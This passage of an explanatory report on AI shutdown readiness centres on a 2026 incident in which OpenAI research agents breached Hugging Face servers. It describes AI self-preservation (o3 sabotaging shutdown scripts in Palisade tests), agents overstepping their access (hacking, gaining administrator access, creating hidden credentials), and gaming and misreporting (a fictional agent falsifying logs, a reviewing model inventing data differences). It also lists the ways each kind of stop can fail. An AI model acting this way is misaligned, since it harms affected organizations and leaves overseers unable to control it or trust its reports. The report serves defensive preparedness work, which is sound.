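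OpenAI had 46 days between the first unauthorized internet access and the breach, far longer than Knight or the Ethiopian pilots had, but it did not stop the agents for good in that time. Speed therefore explains only part of the failure. Once the agents could run commands on a Hugging Face server, however, they needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines. A company that waits for proof of serious harm may therefore have only hours to regain control, instead of weeks.

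### Repairs that depend on AI

Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial AI models. This required submitting large amounts of real attack data, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own equipment. Using AI allowed the company to finish the analysis in hours rather than the usual days.

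Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, most of them extremely long. They gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, although about 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on that model. It missed a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. The researchers noticed no deliberate lies but could not rule them out. They believed they could not have done the investigation in the available time without AI.

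Responders to an AI incident need a separate model, preferably from another developer, that they have already tried on security work, and somewhere to run it, just as Google's engineers needed a connection separate from their congested network in 2019. During the investigation, OpenAI raised the researchers' usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens (pieces of text) a minute. It could not have provided that capacity from its own computing centers if it had needed to shut them down to stop the agents.

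### Computing centers and copies held elsewhere

Although agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, the research model ran on OpenAI's computers. A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run it. OpenAI controlled the weights, so it could move them to restricted storage, remove the copies from their original locations and encrypt them. Hugging Face would still have had to clear any programs the agents had left on its servers.

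The largest models need many specialized chips and a great deal of electricity and cooling, so they are easier to stop than malicious software that can run on any laptop. An operator can disconnect a group of machines without first working out what each agent is doing. Stopping an AI test also does no physical damage, unlike a long shutdown at an aluminum smelter. But a computing center may serve many customers, so the operator needs to be able to switch off one group of machines while leaving the rest running. If hospitals or power companies depend on the model, they also need a manual fallback.

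This advantage is much weaker once other people hold the weights. GLM-5.2's developer could not have switched off the copy that Hugging Face was running on its own equipment. A developer that discovers a dangerous fault in an open-weight model can publish a warning or a corrected version, but each user has to decide whether to stop. Someone who stole the weights could ignore the warning, and the developer might not know where the copy is.

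## What a shutdown plan for AI has to contain

Shutdown readiness is the tested ability to stop an AI system, keep essential work going without it, and restart it safely. To stop the system, an organization needs a list of where it acts, an independent alarm, people with the authority to decide, ways to stop part or all of it, and separate access to the controls. Keeping work going requires a manual fallback and a second supplier, and restarting safely requires clean copies and agreed conditions for restarting. An AI developer can stop its own model at the source, but a bank or hospital that uses someone else's model can usually only cut its own connection, and has to worry more about how to keep working afterwards.

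A written plan is weak evidence that an organization is ready. Citigroup had most of the required trading controls in 2022, and banks can record a plan for leaving a supplier without having tried it. Each part of a shutdown plan therefore needs a test that the organization could fail.

### Finding every place the system acts

An AI model can act through a company's own products, scheduled jobs, tools bought from other firms and accounts that agents have created. The inventory should list each of these, with the credentials it uses, what it can change and who can cut it off. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a playbook from Apollo Research, groups what to check under deployment context (the task and its surroundings), affordances (the resources through which a system can affect the world) and permissions (what it may do with them). It recommends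 giving a system only the permissions it needs. This also makes a shutdown easier, because an agent that can read invoices but not pay them leaves less damage to undo.

A company can test its inventory by checking it for a week against its network records and suppliers' bills. If a program not on the list contacts the model, the inventory fails the test. A developer can ask a separate team to start a few harmless copies of a model in unlikely places, then see whether staff find them all when told to shut the model down. In July 2026, OpenAI took six days to find a version of its research model that it had missed.

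Bills and network records will not reveal everything. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper on cutting the electricity to AI systems, describes a fictional agent that a mid-sized firm runs on rented computers. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations and creates new credentials under the firm's ordinary billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach.

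### Raising the alarm and deciding

In the same scenario, the agent gives the firm falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. An independent alarm has to use records that the agents cannot change, such as a bank's own count of the payments it has sent. An organization can test the alarm by introducing a harmless fault without telling the people on shift, then timing how long they take to notice. It should then repeat the test with the main monitoring switched off.

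Someone on every shift needs the authority to stop the system without asking anyone else. A study for the research organization RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. OpenAI has since set a threshold for its internal tests, which staff should pause if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. A company that uses another firm's model should also have a contract that lets it disconnect without the supplier's consent.

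A good way to test whether the person on duty has the authority to shut down the system is to telephone them at three in the morning. The caller presents the evidence from a real incident, such as the alert after which OpenAI's staff let a test continue on 27 June, and times the decision. If the person asks who else needs to approve, the plan has not given them that authority in practice.

### Stops of several sizes

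A stop can act on one agent, a whole model, a network connection or a building. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that whoever controls a stop may be neither the AI's developer nor its owner. Stops at each technical level can also be narrow or broad. An operator can disconnect a single chip or an entire data center, and a network company can block one address or many.

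Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible stops in order of severity.

| Stop | Who controls it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the system from the network or revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about. |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's equipment. |
| Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised. |
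| Make network companies disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges | They miss one route. |
| Cut off grid electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the agent uses computers abroad. |

Cutting the power is a poor substitute for the other stops. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Running a model also takes far less computing than training it, so a dangerous system could be running in a small facility that the authorities do not know about.

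An organization that only uses AI can stop it in more limited ways, such as by removing an agent's access to one tool, blocking one type of action, or refusing all requests to and from the model.

The shutdown mechanism has to be somewhere the agent cannot change it. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes experiments by the safety group Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3, a model released in 2025, sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs to continue its task. Clearer instructions that shutdown took priority reduced the sabotage, but some models still did it.

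Gruetzemacher distinguishes two uses of a stop. For an accident, such as several AI systems reacting to each other in ways that escalate, he recommends automatic circuit breakers that act quickly and reset easily, like the trading pause in Chicago during the flash crash. For a system that works to undermine control, he recommends a planned series of increasingly severe steps, with staff holding each one until they have verified that the threat is gone. OpenAI needed elements of both approaches in July 2026.

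Gruetzemacher also wants the circuit breaker to leave the AI disconnected if the breaker is compromised. That is a sensible default for a research test. But disconnecting a model that helps a hospital order medicines also does harm, so the hospital needs its fallback ready before it adopts the same default.

Staff should test each stop on a small part of the live system. Someone outside the team should confirm that the activity has ended, because payments or network traffic may continue even when the control panel reads "stopped". If another company controls a stop, the organization can call that company's emergency number to check whether someone answers and can carry out the request.

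### Getting in, restoring and restarting

Staff need a way to reach the shutdown control that does not depend on the AI system or the company's normal logins. Emergency credentials must also be stored where no agent can read them. OpenAI's stored secrets did not meet this requirement. A company can test this emergency access by blocking an on-call engineer's usual accounts and network connection, then asking the engineer to stop a test group of agents.

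A developer needs a clean copy of the model, saved before the fault arose, and of the settings for its tools and safeguards. OpenAI's research model had learned during training to get around its limits, so a version saved late in training might have behaved the same way. A company that uses agents needs copies of its data from before the agents changed it, and a log of every change so that it can reverse the wrong ones. It can test the copies and the log by restoring the data on isolated computers, running the previous day's work and comparing the results.

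Anthropic's customers had reason to want a second supplier in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew two models from all users after a government order. A customer can test a second supplier by sending it 1 percent of live work every week and comparing the answers. The contract with that supplier should reserve enough capacity for the customer's essential work in case many customers switch at once.

Before restarting a system, staff should know what went wrong, have replaced its credentials, and have tried the repaired system on a small share of the work. Gruetzemacher suggests bringing systems back in a "safe mode" for diagnosis until staff have verified the repair. Someone whose bonus does not depend on the product should approve the full restart. A good way to test these conditions is to run a drill in which the organizers give the team a repair that leaves the real fault in place. If the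 conditions still allow a restart, they are too weak. The conditions under which OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July would have failed this drill.

### A payments firm without its agents

In this invented example, a payments firm uses AI agents to settle 12,000 customer disputes a day, spread evenly around the clock. The agents decide whether to refund each customer. The firm can call on 60 trained people every day, each of whom can settle 40 disputes in an eight-hour day.

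The agents settle 12,000 disputes a day and a person can settle 40, so replacing the agents completely would take 300 people. The 60 people available can settle 2,400 a day, or 20 percent of the work, and the other 9,600 join a backlog each day. If the agents can work 10 percent faster than normal when they return, they will clear 1,200 old disputes a day on top of the new ones, and the 60 people can clear another 2,400 if they stay.

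| Days without agents | Backlog | Days to clear it with the 60 people | Days to clear it with agents alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,600 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 28,800 | 8 | 24 |
| 5 | 48,000 | 13 | 40 |
| 10 | 96,000 | 27 | 80 |

The firm has to decide in advance which disputes its people will handle. Suppose that 600 a day involve a card that a thief may still be using, and 1,400 leave a customer without money for food or rent. The staff can settle these 2,000 and 400 others each day. If the firm has ten days to answer an ordinary dispute, the postponed ones start to fall due after the tenth day, at 9,600 a day. The firm can therefore tolerate being without the agents for about ten days.

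Finding the 2,000 urgent disputes would also take staff time. If a person needed one minute to read each of the 12,000 disputes, sorting them would take 200 hours a day, the full shifts of 25 people. The remaining 35 could settle only 1,400 of the 2,000 urgent disputes. The firm therefore needs a simple filter that works when the agents are off, perhaps based on a question in the customer's form.

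To test the fallback, the firm could give 240 real disputes to six people from the ordinary roster, with the agents' tools switched off. If they are out of practice and settle only 25 each in a day, the 60 people can handle 1,500 a day, which does not cover even the urgent work.

A partial shutdown that blocked refunds but let the agents go on gathering evidence could help. A person might then be able to approve 120 prepared cases a day, so sixty people would cover 7,200 disputes a day, or 60 percent. But this is safe only if the fault has not affected the evidence.

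The time condition shows whether the firm could stop the agents soon enough. Suppose a faulty update makes the agents grant every refund when they should refuse half. At 500 disputes an hour, they make 250 wrong payments an hour. If these payments average $80, the firm loses $20,000 an hour. If it can bear a loss of $30,000, the tolerable time T is 90 minutes.

Suppose the firm relies on an hourly report to notice the problem. It may take 60 minutes to notice, 20 to decide, 10 to reach the controls and 15 to stop the agents and hold the refunds that the bank has not yet sent:

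60 + 20 + 10 + 15 = 105 minutes

That is too late. An alarm that sounds after 20 refunds in a row would go off in under three minutes, cutting the total to 48 minutes. Agents that were working properly would set it off by chance only about twice a year. If the manager on duty had to wait an hour for the supplier's permission, the total would rise to 108 minutes, and the firm would miss the limit again.

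A subtler fault takes longer to notice but also leaves more time to respond. If the agents granted 60 percent of refunds where 50 percent was correct, it would take about 400 disputes, or 48 minutes, to distinguish the difference from chance. The firm would lose only $4,000 an hour, so T would be seven and a half hours.

### What published proposals add

Published proposals cover warning signs and decisions more fully than how to carry on without the AI. Somani and colleagues group their recommendations under detection, escalation and containment, and address them mainly to developers and governments. They ask developers to write clear procedures for escalating an incident and to practice them regularly. Stix and colleagues focus on limiting in advance what a system can do, but they also call for emergency plans that are easy to carry out.

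Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, of the Institute for Security and Technology, borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. They list seven signs, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorized acquisition of resources, and six warning levels. At level 1 the signs appear only in research. At level 3 they form a consistent pattern across several products in use, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work. These levels would suit a government following a trend over months, but an engineer on call needs something quicker to check, like the run of 20 refunds. The paper leaves ways of reducing the risk to later publications.

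In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) fit developers' safety policies into the four phases of China's emergency system: preparation, monitoring, response and recovery. They focus mainly on prevention, which they compare to fire-resistant buildings as opposed to fire escapes. Their measures for the response phase include suspending internal as well as public access to a dangerous model, as OpenAI eventually did. For recovery, they recommend investigations that do not seek to punish anyone and regular exercises based on past incidents and near misses.

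Gruetzemacher plans for the harm that a shutdown causes. His mildest responses affect at most one data center. The next class can shut down cloud regions or parts of the network. The most severe responses cut off power and production, and he would require the highest political approval for them. To limit the harm, he recommends strengthening supplies of food, medicine and electricity in advance. He sets aside detection and verification, the steps on which FirstEnergy and OpenAI lost most of their time. The CSET analysis explains who controls each means of shutdown, but not how customers would manage afterwards.

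The Institute for Security and Technology ran two tabletop exercises, which according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues revealed a gap in people's understanding of what a loss of control would involve. Real stops are better evidence than tabletop exercises, which cannot show how long it takes to stop a running system. Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people in February 2024, and Anthropic's withdrawal in June 2026 reached users worldwide. These cases show that developers can switch off a public product, at least when the product does nothing to prevent it. Neither case tested whether hospitals or banks could keep essential work going.

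Developers can also abandon voluntary plans. Zhang and colleagues note that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

### The law in December 2026

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use in hiring, to design them so that people can oversee them and bring them to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. Organizations that use these systems must assign the oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Article 14 does not require a manual fallback. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, until December 2027 at the latest for most systems.

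The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is still a bill. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to take any of these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The events that could lead to an order include a loss of control and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*.

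Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before he joins the House Democratic leadership in January. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. A company without a working way to stop its AI would face fines of up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an emergency order would face up to $20 million a day.

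The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and it applies to a company that offers such a system to others only if the company earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Read literally, the revenue test would exclude a newly released model and probably also the mid-sized firm in Colgan and colleagues' scenario. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others. It might therefore not have covered the breach that prompted it, which began in a test and mainly involved an unreleased model.

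Its reporting deadline is slow compared with other rules, which Zhang and colleagues describe.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | In force | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 72 hours for safety incidents |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches |
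| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in committee | 15 days |

OpenAI's agents lost their access two days after breaking into Hugging Face. A department that learned of such an attack on the fifteenth day would be too late to stop it.

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, which deals with transparency, audits and incident reports. The introduced text would bar states from adding new obligations in these areas. According to a summary Trahan published on 19 November, the bill would instead let states keep stricter laws, but the sponsors have not released matching text. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing and disclosure.

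California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September 2026 to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. An executive order directs state agencies, so it does not by itself oblige developers to install one. Feldgoise and colleagues list the order among several recent proposals, including Senate bill S. 5417 and a House bill from Representative Thomas Kean.

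*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that in September the British government rejected calls for a kill switch, and includes the argument that a British switch could not stop systems built in the United States. That is a fair objection to relying on a national switch. But a British hospital can still disconnect itself from an American model, and it needs a fallback whether or not the government has a switch.

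### Who should be able to order a shutdown

A developer may wait too long to shut down a system because other people would bear much of the harm. Suppose a shutdown would cost the developer $50 million and prevent a loss of $1 billion, of which the developer would bear a tenth. Leaving aside the cost to customers, the shutdown is worthwhile for society as a whole once the chance of the loss exceeds 5 percent, but for the developer only once it exceeds 50 percent. A government with the power to order the shutdown would not have to wait for the developer to decide to stop.

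Supporters of the bill also point out that no American law guarantees that a developer can shut down its system. Lieu told CNBC in August that advanced models were already hacking other companies without authorization (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu (2026)).

The American government has already caused one shutdown without such a law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic said the department acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not verify users' nationality in real time. The department lifted the controls later that month.

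The episode supports both sides, because it shows that officials can get a commercial model switched off quickly, but also that an order aimed at some users can cut off all of them. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes an argument the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein made in Lawfare, an American law and security publication. He thinks the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it or what standard to apply. A statute like Lieu's could supply one, but Lisa Klaassen and Frazier object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lawfare, 2026) that proposals for kill switches are dangerously unclear about who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

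Officials could also misuse this power, for example by threatening a shutdown to win a dispute with a developer. A federal court has already found that one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation. One safeguard would be to have emergency orders expire after a few days unless a judge extends them. Officials could then act quickly but would have to justify the order soon afterwards.

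Attackers could target the shutdown system. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article, opens with a fictional AI that has locked its controllers out of their own servers. An intruder who took over a government's shutdown system could similarly cut off every hospital or power company that relied on the affected models. Requiring each developer's staff to check that an order is genuine and carry out the final step themselves reduces this danger but adds some delay.

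Even clear and well-protected authority to order a shutdown might not work in time. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if private firms refused to act, a shutdown in the United States would realistically have to go through the courts, and that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut off the electricity quickly. They criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide and neglecting how to carry out the decision. Feldgoise and colleagues list what an official would need to know: where the incident is coming from, which shutdown mechanism would end it with the least disruption, who controls that mechanism and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. A government could practice this by ordering a drill shutdown of one small group of a developer's machines and timing it from the first telephone call until someone outside the company confirms that the machines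 have stopped.
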